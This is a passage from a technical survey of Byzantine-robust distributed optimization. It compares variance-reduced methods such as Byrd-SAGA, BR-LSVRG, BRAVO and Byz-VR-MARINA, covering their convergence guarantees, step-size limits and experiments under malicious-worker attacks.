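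In general, the variance of the message is at most L² times the mean squared distance between x and the stored points φⱼ. In the example, this bound is 0.02. As training converges, the worker replaces all its stored gradients with ones computed near the solution, so the distances and the variance go to zero.

The two possible messages average to 0.1, the true gradient, so the correction is unbiased. SAG weights the difference between the new and the stored gradient by 1/m. In the example, it would send 0.2 or 0.1. These messages are less noisy but average to 0.15.

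Updating the table and its average takes little computation. After drawing sample 2, the worker replaces 1.3 with 1.1 and adds (1.1 − 1.3)/2 to the stored average, which changes from 0.2 to 0.1, without summing the table again. The main drawback is memory use, since the table holds m gradients of d numbers each.

### Byrd-SAGA

Wu and colleagues' Byrd-SAGA combines this correction with the geometric median. Before the first round, every honest worker computes all m of its gradients at the initial model, stores them in its table and sends their average. In each later round, the server sends out x and honest workers reply with corrected gradients, while Byzantine workers may reply with anything. The server then takes a step of constant size γ along the geometric median of the replies. It does not need to know f, as long as fewer than half the workers are Byzantine.

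#### What the theorems guarantee

Wu and colleagues proved convergence for Byrd-SAGA and, for comparison, for one-sample SGD with the geometric median. Both theorems assume a smooth, strongly convex loss and a bound on the heterogeneity ζ². The Byrd-SAGA proof also uses smoothness of each sample's loss, although the stated assumption covers only the average. The table omits a small error added by approximating the geometric median. As before, C = (2 − 2δ)/(1 − 2δ).

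| | Robust SGD | Byrd-SAGA |
|---|---|---|
| Needs a bound on gradient noise σ² | Yes | No |
| Step size limit | μ/(2L²) | μ/(4√5 · m²CL²) |
| Factor by which the error shrinks each round | 1 − γμ | 1 − γμ/2 |
| Floor on the squared distance from the minimum | 4C²(σ² + ζ²)/μ² | 10C²ζ²/μ² |

Both methods converge linearly, meaning the error above the floor shrinks by a constant factor per round. Gradient noise raises the error floor of SGD but not of Byrd-SAGA. If all honest workers hold the same data, ζ² = 0 and Byrd-SAGA converges to the exact minimum.

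Because of the constants 10 and 4, Byrd-SAGA has the lower bound only if σ² is more than 1.5 times ζ², so the theorems give no reason to prefer it when heterogeneity exceeds gradient noise. The condition easily holds when an operator splits one dataset at random, since ζ² is then about σ²/m. With m = 1,000 samples per worker, Byrd-SAGA's bound is about 400 times lower.

Gradient noise does not contribute to the error floor because of a feedback effect. Let S be the mean squared distance between the current model and the stored points, averaged over honest workers. The variance of honest messages is at most L²S, so a small S limits the harm attackers can do. The model can then get closer to the minimum, where its steps are shorter and new stored points lie closer together, which reduces S further. The proof adds a suitably weighted S to the squared distance from the minimum and shows that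 the sum shrinks each round until only the ζ² term remains.

An earlier conference version of the work, *Byzantine-Resilient Distributed Finite-Sum Optimization over Networks* by Wu, Ling and colleagues, had a much weaker result. Its floor still contained σ² and a term for the largest possible gradient.

#### The step size limit

The guarantee holds only for extremely small steps, because the maximum step size shrinks with the square of the local dataset size. Wu and colleagues' main experiment had about 1,000 samples per worker and 20 Byzantine workers among 70, so C is 10/3 and the maximum is about 3.4 × 10⁻⁸ · μ/L². The penalty in their loss ensures that μ is at least 0.01, and L can never be smaller than μ, so the maximum is at most 3.4 × 10⁻⁶ for any data. They used a step of 0.02, which is about 6,000 times larger than that. With the less favourable values L = 1 and μ = 0.01, their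 step would be about 60 million times the maximum.

Steps that small would be useless in practice. Even in the best possible case, where L equals μ, the squared error is guaranteed to halve only after about 41 million rounds.

Much of this limit comes from the proof. Each round, a worker replaces one of its m stored gradients, which on average multiplies S by 1 − 1/m. To account for the model's movement, the proof also uses an inequality with a free parameter. Wu and colleagues set this parameter to 1/m, so the factor becomes (1 + 1/m)(1 − 1/m) = 1 − 1/m². With 1,000 samples, the proof therefore uses only a thousandth of each round's actual improvement. Setting the parameter to 1/(2m) would give a factor of at most 1 − 1/(2m), and the same argument would allow steps of order 1/m.

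### How Byrd-SAGA performed

Wu and colleagues tested Byrd-SAGA with 50 honest and 20 Byzantine workers under three attacks:

- In the Gaussian attack, Byzantine workers send random vectors with a variance of 30, centred on the honest mean.
- In the sign-flipping attack, they send −3 times the honest mean.
- In the zero-gradient attack, they send −2.5 times the honest mean, which makes all 70 messages sum to zero.

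They first trained logistic regression models on two datasets, IJCNN1 with 49,990 samples and COVTYPE with 581,012, which they split evenly among the honest workers. For each method they chose the step size that worked best without attackers. One-sample SGD, batch-50 SGD and SAGA all failed under attack when used with a plain average. With the geometric median on IJCNN1, SAGA (then called Byrd-SAGA) came much closer to the minimum than either SGD method, and batch-50 SGD did better than one-sample SGD.

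The measured variance of honest messages on IJCNN1 had the same order:

| Method | Approximate variance of honest messages | New gradients per worker per round |
|---|---|---|
| SGD | 10⁻¹ | 1 |
| SGD with batches of 50 | 10⁻² | 50 |
| Byrd-SAGA | 10⁻³ | 1 |

On COVTYPE, where each worker had over 11,000 samples, Byrd-SAGA and batch-50 SGD had about the same variance and reached a similar loss. Byrd-SAGA reached that loss faster because it could take larger steps.

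To test the prediction for ζ² = 0, Wu and colleagues gave every honest worker the whole IJCNN1 dataset. Byrd-SAGA's error then vanished, while the errors of both SGD methods did not change. Each worker had 50 times as many samples as before, and all the step sizes were 50 times smaller. The theoretical limit on Byrd-SAGA's step size falls by a factor of 2,500, so this experiment also used steps far above what the theory allows.

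They also tried other aggregators with the SAGA correction. The geometric median did best under the Gaussian attack and Krum did best under the other two attacks, although Krum requires the number of Byzantine workers as an input.

#### Neural network results

To test on a non-convex problem, Wu and colleagues trained a network with one hidden layer of 50 neurons on MNIST for 15,000 rounds. The table shows the network's final accuracy in per cent, with the geometric median as aggregator.

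| Attack | SGD | SGD with batches of 50 | Byrd-SAGA |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 92.3 | 98.0 | 96.3 |
| Gaussian | 92.5 | 98.0 | 96.4 |
| Sign flipping | 0.03 | 90.3 | 86.4 |
| Zero gradient | 26.2 | 81.5 | 92.4 |

Batch-50 SGD beats Byrd-SAGA by 3.9 points under sign flipping but loses to it by 10.9 points under the zero-gradient attack. The attacks do not easily explain these opposite results, because they are similar, with attackers sending −3 times the honest mean in the first and −2.5 times in the second. Chance may account for some of the difference, since Wu and colleagues report one figure per setting. The larger step size for batch-50 SGD (0.5, compared with 0.1 for the other two methods) may also contribute.

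The methods differ more clearly in computation. A worker using batches of 50 computed 750,000 gradients, while one using Byrd-SAGA computed about 16,200, including those needed to fill its table. Byrd-SAGA therefore reached comparable accuracy while computing about 46 times fewer gradients.

The conference version reports the same figures but describes the sign-flipping attack as sending +4 times the honest mean. The multiplier of −3 fits the results better. With a plain average, +4 would only make the steps longer, whereas −3 would reverse their direction, which would explain why accuracy fell to about 0.1%, far worse than random guessing.

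All three attacks are crude because the attackers, unlike those in ALIE, do not try to keep their messages within the spread of the honest ones. Once SAGA has made the honest messages nearly equal, a message of −3 times their mean stands out unless the mean is close to zero. The experiments show that Byrd-SAGA handles conspicuous messages well, but they do not test it against attackers who keep their messages within the remaining noise.

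### Replacing the table with a snapshot

SVRG avoids the table by correcting every sample with the same old model. The worker stores a snapshot w of the model and the full gradient at w. When it draws a sample j, it computes that sample's gradient at both x and w and sends

vᵢ = g(x; j) − g(w; j) + ∇Fᵢ(w)

Suppose the two samples have gradients x − 1 and 3x + 1, so the full gradient is their average, 2x. Let the current point be x = 0.1 and the snapshot be w = 0.3, where the full gradient is 0.6.

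| Sample drawn | Gradient at x | Gradient at w | Full gradient at w | Message |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.9 | −0.7 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| 2 | 1.3 | 1.9 | 0.6 | 0.0 |

The messages average to the true gradient, 0.2, and their variance is 0.04, compared with 1.21 for the plain gradients. Some noise remains because the two gradients change at different rates as x moves. If both had the same slope, as in the SAGA example, the correction would remove all of it.

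The worker must update the snapshot from time to time, because the correction works well only while w is close to x. The original SVRG method does this at the start of each cycle of updates. In loopless SVRG (LSVRG), which has no such cycles, the worker makes the current model its new snapshot with a small probability p in each round. When it does, it has to compute a full gradient.

With batches of b samples and p = b/m, an LSVRG worker computes 2b gradients per round for its message and, on average, another b for the snapshot. This is about three times as many as SAGA or SGD computes with the same batch size, but the worker stores only two vectors instead of SAGA's m gradients.

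#### Robust loopless SVRG

Fedin and Gorbunov (2023), in *Byzantine-Robust Loopless Stochastic Variance-Reduced Gradient*, proposed BR-LSVRG, which combines LSVRG with a robust aggregator that need not be the geometric median. *Byzantine Resilient Non-Convex SVRG with Distributed Batch Gradient Computations* (2019) had already analysed another version of SVRG against Byzantine workers, although Fedin and Gorbunov presented theirs as the first such study. In the 2019 analysis, the batch size needed to counter Byzantine workers is proportional to 1/ε, where ε is the target error.

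Fedin and Gorbunov assumed that every worker can use the whole dataset, so ζ² = 0, and that the loss is strongly convex. They proved two results with different batch size requirements.

For any batch size, BR-LSVRG converges linearly to an error floor of about 16κσ²/(bμ²). This bound is surprisingly weak for a variance-reduction method, since it still contains σ² and, at b = 1, is four times as high as the bound of Wu and colleagues for plain robust SGD. The proof bounds the noise at x and the noise at the snapshot separately, so it doesn't account for their cancellation. Fedin and Gorbunov nevertheless believe that, in the worst case, BR-LSVRG cannot avoid a floor with small batches, because robust aggregation biases the updates.

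With large enough batches, BR-LSVRG converges linearly to the exact minimum, and the theorem needs no bound on σ². At the largest permitted step, 1/(144L), each batch must contain at least 72κL/μ samples. In the paper's experiments, 3 of 16 workers were Byzantine, so κ was at least 0.3, and the penalty in the loss guaranteed only that μ was at least L/1,000. The theorem could therefore require batches of 21,600 samples, which is more than two of the four datasets contained.

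BR-LSVRG has a much better guarantee than Byrd-SAGA when the batch requirement holds. The number of rounds grows in proportion to L/μ + m/b for BR-LSVRG and to (mL/(bμ))²/(1 − 2δ) for Byrd-SAGA. With m = 10,000, b = 2,000, L/μ = 10 and 3 of 16 workers Byzantine, these expressions give 15 and 4,000. Both expressions omit constants, and part of the gap reflects the loose proof for Byrd-SAGA.

#### Tests against subtler attacks

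Fedin and Gorbunov trained logistic regression models under sign flipping, label flipping, ALIE and inner product manipulation (IPM). These tests are more demanding than those of Wu and colleagues because they include ALIE and IPM, whose malicious gradients can be hard to distinguish from ordinary gradient noise.

BR-LSVRG performed far better than its theory required. With batches of 1% of the dataset (81 to 497 samples), it reached very high accuracy in every run. Even with one sample per round, the loss always came within 10⁻⁵ of its minimum.

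They then compared BR-LSVRG with Byrd-SAGA, again with batches of 1% of the data. Both methods used a step size of 5/(2L), 30 times the largest that BR-LSVRG's theory allows. BR-LSVRG reached a lower loss on every dataset and under every attack, and smaller steps did not help Byrd-SAGA.

The comparison does not separate the effect of the SVRG correction from that of the aggregator. Byrd-SAGA uses the plain geometric median, while BR-LSVRG needs a rule with a stronger guarantee, such as the geometric median of averages over random groups of messages. Still, the results show that a method that corrects gradients with stored ones can withstand the ALIE and IPM attacks on convex problems.

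### Training without a server

In decentralised training, there is no server to aggregate messages. Each worker keeps its own model xᵢ and exchanges models with its neighbours in a network. Peng, Li and Ling (2023), in *Byzantine-Robust Decentralized Stochastic Optimization with Stochastic Gradient Noise-Independent Learning Error*, adapted both corrections to this setting. The resulting methods, BRAVO-SAGA and BRAVO-LSVRG, share the update

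xᵢ ← xᵢ − γ · (vᵢ + λ · Σ sign(xᵢ − xₖ))

where vᵢ is the SAGA or LSVRG message, the sum runs over the worker's neighbours k, and λ is a positive constant. The sign function returns −1, 0 or +1 for each coordinate. Each neighbour therefore pulls each coordinate by at most γλ, however extreme a model it sends.

The parameter λ must be large enough to make honest workers agree on one model, and the more their data differ, the larger it must be. But a larger λ also gives Byzantine neighbours more influence. For strongly convex losses and steps of order 1/m, Peng and colleagues proved linear convergence to an error floor that does not contain σ². One part of the floor is of order λ²d · Σfᵢ², where fᵢ is the number of Byzantine neighbours of honest worker i, and the other shrinks with the step size.

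They also proved that no method of this kind can avoid the λ²d · Σfᵢ² part. Suppose every honest worker has three Byzantine neighbours and a loss of x²/2 − 3λx, which is lowest at x = 3λ. All honest models start at zero, where the gradient is −3λ. If the Byzantine neighbours all send negative numbers, the sign terms add up to +3λ and cancel the gradient, so the honest models stay at zero.

Gradient noise has a different effect here than in training with a server. Peng and colleagues compared their methods with DRSA, an earlier method that uses the same update with plain stochastic gradients. With a constant step size, DRSA has an extra error proportional to γσ². Shrinking the steps can remove this error, because the sign function limits attackers' influence however noisy the honest gradients are, but DRSA then converges more slowly than linearly. The corrections remove the error from noise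 while keeping convergence fast, but they do not lower the final error below what DRSA can eventually reach.

#### Measured variance and accuracy

Peng and colleagues trained linear classifiers on MNIST and on Fashion-MNIST, a similar dataset of clothing images. They used 100 workers and connected each pair with a probability of one half. In most tests 20 workers were Byzantine.

Experiments without attackers isolated the gradient noise of the three methods. Both corrections lowered the total variance of the workers' gradients compared with DRSA. The uncorrected noise was much higher on Fashion-MNIST than on MNIST. These findings match the results under Gaussian and sign-flipping attacks, where the corrected methods learned faster and more accurately than DRSA, with a larger advantage on Fashion-MNIST. The results are shown as curves, without exact figures.

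In another test, each worker held images of only one class, and the Byzantine workers all sent copies of one honest worker's model. The Byzantine workers held all the data for two of the ten classes, so the honest workers could reach at most 80% accuracy. Both BRAVO methods and DRSA came close to that limit, while two methods based on trimmed means failed. DRSA uses the sign-based update without variance reduction, so the update accounts for the good results.

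A practical weakness is that an operator would have to choose λ without knowing which attack to expect. Peng and colleagues used 0.005 against Gaussian attacks, 0.0001 against sign flipping and 0.02 against copied models. In the test with copied models, values ten times larger or smaller than 0.02 gave worse results.

### What later methods kept

*BROADCAST* (Zhu and Ling, 2021) kept both the table of gradients and the geometric median, and added compression. Zhu and Ling showed that compressing SAGA's messages directly adds noise in which attackers can again hide. The server and each worker therefore keep identical copies of a reference vector, and the worker compresses only the difference between its corrected gradient and that vector. The reference vector follows the gradient over time, so the difference and the compression noise both shrink.

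BROADCAST's error floor depends on ζ² but not on σ² or the size of the gradients. In tests with the three attacks that Wu and colleagues used, BROADCAST sent 10% of the entries and worked about as well as Byrd-SAGA without compression.

These tests, too, used settings far outside those the theory covers. Zhu and Ling kept the step limit of order 1/m², and their theorem allows almost no compression. It requires ω ≤ μ²/(56L²C²), where ω is the variance that compression adds relative to the squared length of the message. With 20 Byzantine workers among 70, this bound is at most 0.0016, whereas sending a random 10% of the entries gives ω = 9.

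Later work kept Byrd-SAGA's idea of using variance reduction against Byzantine workers more than it kept the method's components. *Theoretical Foundations of Communication-Efficient, Robust, and Practical Distributed and Federated Optimization* (2026) credits Wu and colleagues with being the first to use this idea, but considers the guarantees of Byz-VR-MARINA the best available.

Gorbunov and colleagues, who developed Byz-VR-MARINA, kept Byrd-SAGA's finite dataset, constant step size and aim of linear convergence when workers share the same data. They replaced the geometric median with a general robust aggregator and extended the theory to non-convex losses. They also dropped the SAGA correction, because its analysis relies on unbiased updates and because Byrd-SAGA's proven rate is much worse than ordinary SAGA's, even without attackers. They left Byrd-SAGA out of their experiments because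 its memory use grows with the number of local samples and because storing a gradient for each sample does not suit software such as PyTorch, which computes gradients for whole batches.

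## Recursive estimators and the problem of biased aggregation

SAGA and SVRG messages are unbiased, meaning that on average they equal the worker's full gradient. Proofs of fast convergence in ordinary training rely on this property, but the output of a robust aggregator generally lacks it. Gorbunov and colleagues consider this the main reason Byrd-SAGA's guarantee is so weak. Their method, Byz-VR-MARINA, uses a recursive estimator, which updates the previous gradient estimate instead of correcting each new gradient. The analysis of such estimators must account for bias even when there are no attackers.

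### Why bias does more harm than noise

Suppose the server takes a step along v = ∇F(x) + e, where e is an error. The squared distance to the minimum x* is then

‖x − x*‖² − 2γ⟨v, x − x*⟩ + γ²‖v‖²

If e averages to zero, it drops out of the middle term and matters only in the last term, which has a factor of γ² and is small for short steps. If e has a non-zero average, it stays in the middle term, which has a factor of γ. Progress toward the minimum has the same factor, so shorter steps do not make the bias less harmful.

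A robust aggregator can cause such a bias even without attackers. Suppose three honest workers each send 0 with probability 2/3 and 3 with probability 1/3, so the true mean is 1. The median is 3 only if at least two workers send 3, which happens in 7 of 27 cases, so its average is about 0.78. All known robust aggregators are biased in general, so switching to another one does not solve the problem.

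With m = 1,000 samples per worker, L/μ = 10, one sample per round and no attackers, ordinary SAGA needs on the order of m + L/μ = 1,010 rounds, while Byrd-SAGA's bound is on the order of (mL/μ)², or 100 million. The avoidable step in Wu and colleagues' proof accounts for a factor of m, so bias does not explain the whole gap. Without that step, the bound would be about 100,000 rounds, still about a hundred times that of SAGA.

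### Updating the last estimate

The recursive estimator comes from SARAH, a 2017 method for ordinary training, and its 2021 variant PAGE. With a small probability p, a PAGE worker computes its full gradient. Otherwise it draws b samples, computes their gradients at both the new model and the previous one, and adds the average difference to its last estimate:

v_new = v_old + (1/b) · Σⱼ [g(x_new; j) − g(x_old; j)]

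An SVRG worker also computes each sample's gradient at two models, but its snapshot may be many rounds old. Here the older model is always from the previous step. The update is the same as STORM with β = 1, so old errors do not fade, and only the occasional full gradient removes them.

Suppose a worker has two samples with gradients x − 1 and 3x + 1, which average to a full gradient of 2x. At x = 0.1, the worker's estimate is 0.3, which is 0.1 too high. The model then moves to x = 0.04.

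| Sample drawn | Gradient at 0.1 | Gradient at 0.04 | Difference | New estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.90 | −0.96 | −0.06 | 0.24 |
| 2 | 1.30 | 1.12 | −0.18 | 0.12 |

The two new estimates each lie 0.06 from their average, which is how far the model moved. Plain gradients at the new model lie 1.04 from their average, so the recursive update has about 300 times less variance. But the recursive estimates average 0.18, while the true gradient is 0.08, because the old error of 0.1 has carried over.

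Conditional on the earlier rounds, this inherited error is a bias. Malinovsky, Richtárik and colleagues (2023) explain in *Byzantine Robustness and Partial Participation Can Be Achieved at Once* that, because the estimator is already biased, the additional bias from a robust aggregator causes no serious difficulty, in theory or in practice.

### How Byz-VR-MARINA works

Byz-VR-MARINA is an earlier method, VR-MARINA, with a robust aggregator in place of the average. Without compression, it works as follows:

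1. Before the first round, each honest worker sends its full gradient, and the server aggregates the messages into a first estimate g.
2. In each round, the server draws a random bit that equals 1 with probability p. It sends the bit and g to all workers.
3. Each honest worker computes the new model, x_new = x − γg.
4. If the bit is 1, an honest worker sends its full gradient at x_new. If the bit is 0, it draws b samples and sends the average difference between their gradients at x_new and at x. Byzantine workers may send anything.
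5. If the bit is 0, the server adds g to every message.
6. The server applies the robust aggregator to the resulting n vectors, and the output becomes the new g.

The server adds the same g to every message, so any error in g shifts all the honest vectors equally without spreading them apart. If workers have the same data, the honest vectors are identical whenever the bit is 1. The aggregator then returns the exact gradient, which erases all earlier errors.

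When the bit is 0, honest vectors differ only because workers draw different samples for their gradient differences. Let ℓ² be a number such that the variance of a one-sample gradient difference is at most ℓ² times the squared distance between the two models. In the example above, ℓ = 1. The expected squared spread of the honest vectors is then at most

(ℓ²/b) · ‖x_new − x‖² = (ℓ²γ²/b) · ‖g‖²

The spread shrinks along with the steps, so attackers gradually lose the noise in which they hide.

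Gorbunov and colleagues average the messages in random groups, then aggregate the averages with Krum or a median. This method does not require the size of the spread as an input.

### Guarantees for workers with the same data

For smooth non-convex losses, Gorbunov and colleagues proved that a model picked at random from the first T rounds has an expected squared gradient norm of at most 2F₀/(γT). Here F₀ is the initial loss minus the minimum loss, and the step size must satisfy

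γ ≤ 1/(L + √A), where A = (6(1 − p)/p) · (2κ/p + 1/(2(n − f))) · ℓ²/b

The bound has no error floor and falls as 1/T, compared with 1/T^(2/3) for STORM and 1/√T for ordinary momentum. Attackers affect only A, which determines how small the step size must be.

The two terms in the second bracket of A differ because attackers can choose the direction of their errors. With p = 0.01, about 100 rounds pass between full gradients. If attackers push the estimate by 0.01 in the same direction every round, the errors add up to 1. Random errors of the same size partly cancel and typically add up to only 0.1. The attackers' term therefore has an extra factor of 1/p. Having more honest workers take part shrinks only the random errors.

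The proof does not require g to be unbiased. It uses the fact that one step lowers the loss by at least

(γ/2)‖∇F(x)‖² + (1/(2γ) − L/2)‖x_new − x‖² − (γ/2)‖g − ∇F(x)‖²

The last term accounts for error in the estimate. Each new contribution to that error is at most proportional to the squared step length ‖x_new − x‖². If the steps are short enough, the middle term outweighs these contributions.

Under the Polyak-Łojasiewicz condition, Byz-VR-MARINA converges linearly to the minimum if the steps are slightly shorter and also satisfy γ ≤ p/(4μ). The expected gap between the loss and its minimum is then at most a constant times (1 − γμ)ᵀ. This guarantee holds for any batch size, whereas BR-LSVRG reaches the exact minimum only with sufficiently large batches.

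#### Why the batch size still matters

A natural choice is p = b/m, which makes the average cost of the full gradients about b gradient evaluations per round. Apart from constants, reaching a gradient norm of ε then takes

(1/ε²) · (1 + √(cδm²/b³ + m/(b²n)))

rounds, where cδ corresponds to κ/2. The bracket equals one for gradient descent with exact gradients. The table shows its value for m = 10,000 samples and n = 20 workers.

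| Batch size b | No attackers (cδ = 0) | cδ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 23 | 3,163 |
| 10 | 3.2 | 101 |
| 100 | 1.2 | 4.2 |
| 1,000 | 1.02 | 1.1 |

Without attackers, there is little reason to use a batch larger than about √m = 100, but with attackers the number of rounds keeps falling noticeably until b reaches about ∛(cδm²), which is 215 here. Batch size therefore still matters with variance reduction. A batch of 1,000 needs about a quarter as many rounds as a batch of 100, but each round uses about nine times as many gradient evaluations, so the total is higher.

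These values are optimistic. Restoring the theorem's constants raises 4.2 to about 16 and 1.1 to about 1.5. A cδ of 0.1 also corresponds to a κ of 0.2, which is close to the best any rule can achieve with three Byzantine workers among 20. With the κ proven for the geometric median, the bracket is 18 at b = 100 and 1.5 at b = 1,000, even without the constants.

The analysis also covers importance sampling, in which workers more often draw samples whose gradients can change quickly and give those samples less weight to compensate. If 99 samples have a smoothness constant of 1 and one has a constant of 100, the general bound on ℓ² is about 101 for uniform sampling and about 4 for importance sampling. In the worst case, uniform sampling makes ℓ² larger by a factor of m. Importance sampling therefore leaves attackers less room without requiring larger batches, provided that workers know roughly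 how quickly each sample's gradient can change.

#### When the faster rate pays off

The advantage over momentum appears only for strict targets. To compare the methods, take b = 100, σ² = 100 and cδ = 0.1 with the same m and n, and set all smoothness constants and F₀ to 1. The bounds that Gorbunov and colleagues compiled then give these approximate numbers of rounds, again without numerical constants:

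| Target gradient norm ε | Momentum | STORM | Byz-VR-MARINA |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.2 | 1.4 | 4.2 |
| 0.1 | 1,600 | 490 | 420 |
| 0.01 | 15 million | 400,000 | 42,000 |

In this example, Byz-VR-MARINA offers no benefit to an operator who needs only a rough solution, and each of its rounds requires about three times as many gradient evaluations as a round of momentum.

The methods also rest on different assumptions. The bounds for momentum and STORM require a fixed limit σ² on the gradient noise, which may not exist. For the samples with gradients x − 1 and 3x + 1, the variance is (x + 1)², which grows without limit as x moves away from −1, while ℓ stays at 1. Byz-VR-MARINA instead requires the noise in a gradient difference to vanish as the two models approach each other. This fails if each evaluation adds fresh noise, as random image distortions would unless the worker applied the same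 distortion at both models.

#### A memoryless server without an error floor

Byz-VR-MARINA does not track which worker sent which message, yet it avoids the error floor that Karimireddy and colleagues proved for such permutation-invariant methods. Their lower bound applies to workers that send gradients with persistent noise, so the two results are consistent. In their construction, a rare gradient differs from the usual one by a constant, which cancels when a worker subtracts two gradients of the same sample. A full gradient includes the exact average of this constant.

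The lack of individual records may also keep attackers from gaining anything by changing identity between rounds, a tactic that can defeat momentum. The proof for workers with the same data appears to need only a limited share of Byzantine workers in each round, not the same Byzantine workers throughout. Gorbunov and colleagues did not examine this case.

### Tests on small datasets

In their main experiment, Gorbunov and colleagues trained a logistic regression model on a9a with four honest workers and one Byzantine worker, each of which had the whole dataset. The workers used batches of 32, and the server took the coordinate-wise median of averages over groups of two. They tested five conditions: no attack, label flipping, sign flipping, ALIE and inner product manipulation (IPM). Byz-VR-MARINA converged linearly, but SGD and momentum did not.

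The result confirms the theory in a very favourable setting but is weak evidence about resistance to strong attacks. All methods used fixed step sizes, and with fixed steps and persistent noise, SGD and momentum generally level off above the minimum even without attackers. ALIE was probably also mild, because Baruch and colleagues' formula gives a shift of at most about 0.25 standard deviations for one attacker among five workers.

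A second test compared the recursive estimator with an SVRG correction, using logistic regression with a non-convex penalty. Only Byz-VR-MARINA approached the exact solution, both without an attack and under ALIE. BR-LSVRG later did well on convex problems with a stronger aggregator, so this result does not rule out SVRG corrections.

The advantage was less clear when each worker held a separate part of the data. Gorbunov and colleagues shuffled a9a, divided it among 15 honest workers, and added five Byzantine workers. Both Byz-VR-MARINA and momentum consistently beat plain SGD. Byz-VR-MARINA did best without an attack and under ALIE and IPM, while momentum did best under label flipping and sign flipping. Results on a second dataset, w8a, were similar. A random split produces only small differences between workers, but the error floor from such differences in Byz-VR-MARINA's guarantee grows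 with 1/p.

#### Strong fluctuations in a harder test

The a9a test in which Li and colleagues saw Byz-VR-MARINA's loss fluctuate under attack was harder than the main experiment. Eight of the 20 workers were Byzantine, which raised the lowest possible κ from 1/3 to 2. Workers also held different data, drew one sample per round instead of 32, and sent a random tenth of the entries of each gradient difference.

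This form of compression adds noise because workers must scale the chosen entries up tenfold to keep the message correct on average. For workers with the same data, the factor ℓ²/b in the bound on the spread becomes 9L² + 10ℓ²/b, which makes the bound 19 times as large when b = 1 and ℓ = L. Larger batches do not reduce the 9L² term, but the whole bound still shrinks with the squared step length.

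The test therefore does not show whether the fluctuations came from the recursive estimator, the compression, the differences in data or the large share of attackers. Still, it shows that linear convergence with one attacker among five workers does not reliably predict similar convergence under harder conditions.

### Keeping attackers' errors from accumulating

In Byz-VR-MARINA, an attacker's error becomes part of g and stays in every later estimate until the next full-gradient round. Byz-DASHA-PAGE, which Rammal and colleagues proposed in 2024, avoids this by keeping a separate running estimate for each worker. The server aggregates these estimates afresh in every round, so aggregation errors do not carry over from one round to the next.

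In Li and colleagues' comparison of the proven bounds, the number of rounds Byz-DASHA-PAGE needs still grows as 1/ε², but the part due to Byzantine workers grows with √m, compared with m for Byz-VR-MARINA. With m = 10,000 samples per worker, these factors are 100 and 10,000. The error floor from differences in the workers' data also no longer has a factor of 1/p. Like Byz-VR-MARINA, however, Byz-DASHA-PAGE is designed for fixed datasets and occasionally needs full gradients.

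### Rounds with a Byzantine majority

Large federated systems cannot involve every device in every round, and a small random sample may consist mostly of attackers. If five of 20 workers are Byzantine and the server picks four at random, at least three of the four are Byzantine in about 3% of rounds, and no aggregator can protect those rounds.

Malinovsky and colleagues solve this problem by clipping the gradient differences in Byz-VR-MARINA. The server shortens every difference to a length of at most

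λ = 2L · ‖x_new − x‖

where L now bounds the smoothness of each sample's loss. Without compression, an honest difference has at most half this length, so clipping never changes it. A Byzantine difference can be no longer than λ, even if every sampled worker is Byzantine. As training settles and the steps get shorter, this limit shrinks too.

This limit does not protect the full-gradient rounds, because workers then send full gradients rather than small differences. In these rounds, which occur with probability p, the server must pick enough workers to rule out a Byzantine majority. With five Byzantine workers among 20, it needs at least 11. The proven error bound then falls as 1/T, as for Byz-VR-MARINA, but the steps must be shorter if Byzantine workers often exceed the share that the aggregator tolerates.

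#### An attack on small samples

Malinovsky and colleagues tested the method, Byz-VR-MARINA-PP, on a9a with 15 honest and five Byzantine workers, who all had the full dataset. The server picked 20% of the workers in each round. The attackers behaved honestly until they made up a majority of the workers picked, then tried to push the model back to its starting point. The model remained stuck there without clipping but converged linearly with it. The clipped method also needed less total computation than when all workers took part in every round. Other clipping limits also gave linear convergence, but a poor choice slowed it down.

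This attack targets the weakness that clipping removes, so Malinovsky and colleagues also tested four attacks on MNIST, with workers holding different data. Clipping did not reduce performance and sometimes improved it. Without clipping, no aggregator withstood the attack that pushes the model back to its starting point. However, Malinovsky and colleagues used momentum instead of the recursive estimator in these tests because they consider standard variance reduction ineffective for neural networks. They have not yet proved that clipping works with momentum.

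The 2026 thesis *Theoretical Foundations of Communication-Efficient, Robust, and Practical Distributed and Federated Optimization* also analyses versions of these methods that never compute a full gradient. Replacing the full gradient with a large batch reduces the computation needed for a restart, but it leaves some noise that can conceal attacks, even when all workers have the same data.

### Optimal methods without recursive estimates

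Shi, Peng and colleagues (2025) describe their methods in *Optimal Complexity in Byzantine-Robust Distributed Stochastic Optimization with Data Heterogeneity* as combining variance reduction with Nesterov's acceleration. By variance reduction they mean averaging over a batch of fresh samples, not using a recursive estimator or a correction with stored gradients. Nesterov's acceleration reduces the number of rounds by evaluating gradients slightly ahead of the current model, in the direction of its latest move.

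The acceleration does not reduce noise the way worker momentum does. In the strongly convex method, the new gradient keeps its full weight while older gradients are added to it, so the result is not a weighted average. The method must therefore reduce noise through larger batches. It runs in stages and doubles the batch size from one stage to the next. If L/μ = 100, each stage after the first lasts about 42 rounds.

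#### The lower bounds

Shi and colleagues proved how many gradients each honest worker must compute to bring the gradient norm within ε of the unavoidable floor from differences in data. This floor is of order √κ · ζ. Apart from constants, the lower bounds are:

| Loss | Gradients per honest worker |
|---|---|
| Strongly convex | κσ²/ε² + σ²/((n − f)ε²) + √(L/μ) · log(1/ε) |
| Non-convex | LF₀ · (κσ²/ε⁴ + σ²/((n − f)ε⁴) + 1/ε²) |

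The term κσ²/ε² arises because variation among honest messages can stop the model from moving. Suppose the gradient norm at the start is 2ε. If the spread of honest messages is large enough, a κ-robust aggregator may return zero, and the model stays where it is. Reducing the spread enough to prevent this requires averaging over on the order of κσ²/ε² samples, the same threshold as in the downhill condition.

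For non-convex losses, Shi and colleagues match both the floor and the number of gradients up to logarithmic factors by solving a series of strongly convex problems. The bound for momentum with a robust aggregator was already close, with the same main terms plus some additional ones.

For strongly convex losses, they describe the match as exact, but their bounds agree in how they depend on ε, σ² and κ and leave a gap that depends on L/μ. The floor they achieve is higher than the lower bound by a factor of √(L/μ), and the noise terms are higher by a factor of (L/μ)^(3/2). For L/μ = 100, these factors are 10 and 1,000.

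These lower bounds do not apply to Byz-VR-MARINA or STORM, which both need fewer than 1/ε⁴ gradients for non-convex losses when workers share the same data. Shi and colleagues prove the bounds only for workers that combine past gradients with non-negative weights and evaluate each random sample at a single model. Byz-VR-MARINA and STORM use recursive estimators, which evaluate the same sample at two models and subtract one gradient from the other.

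## Computation, memory and communication costs

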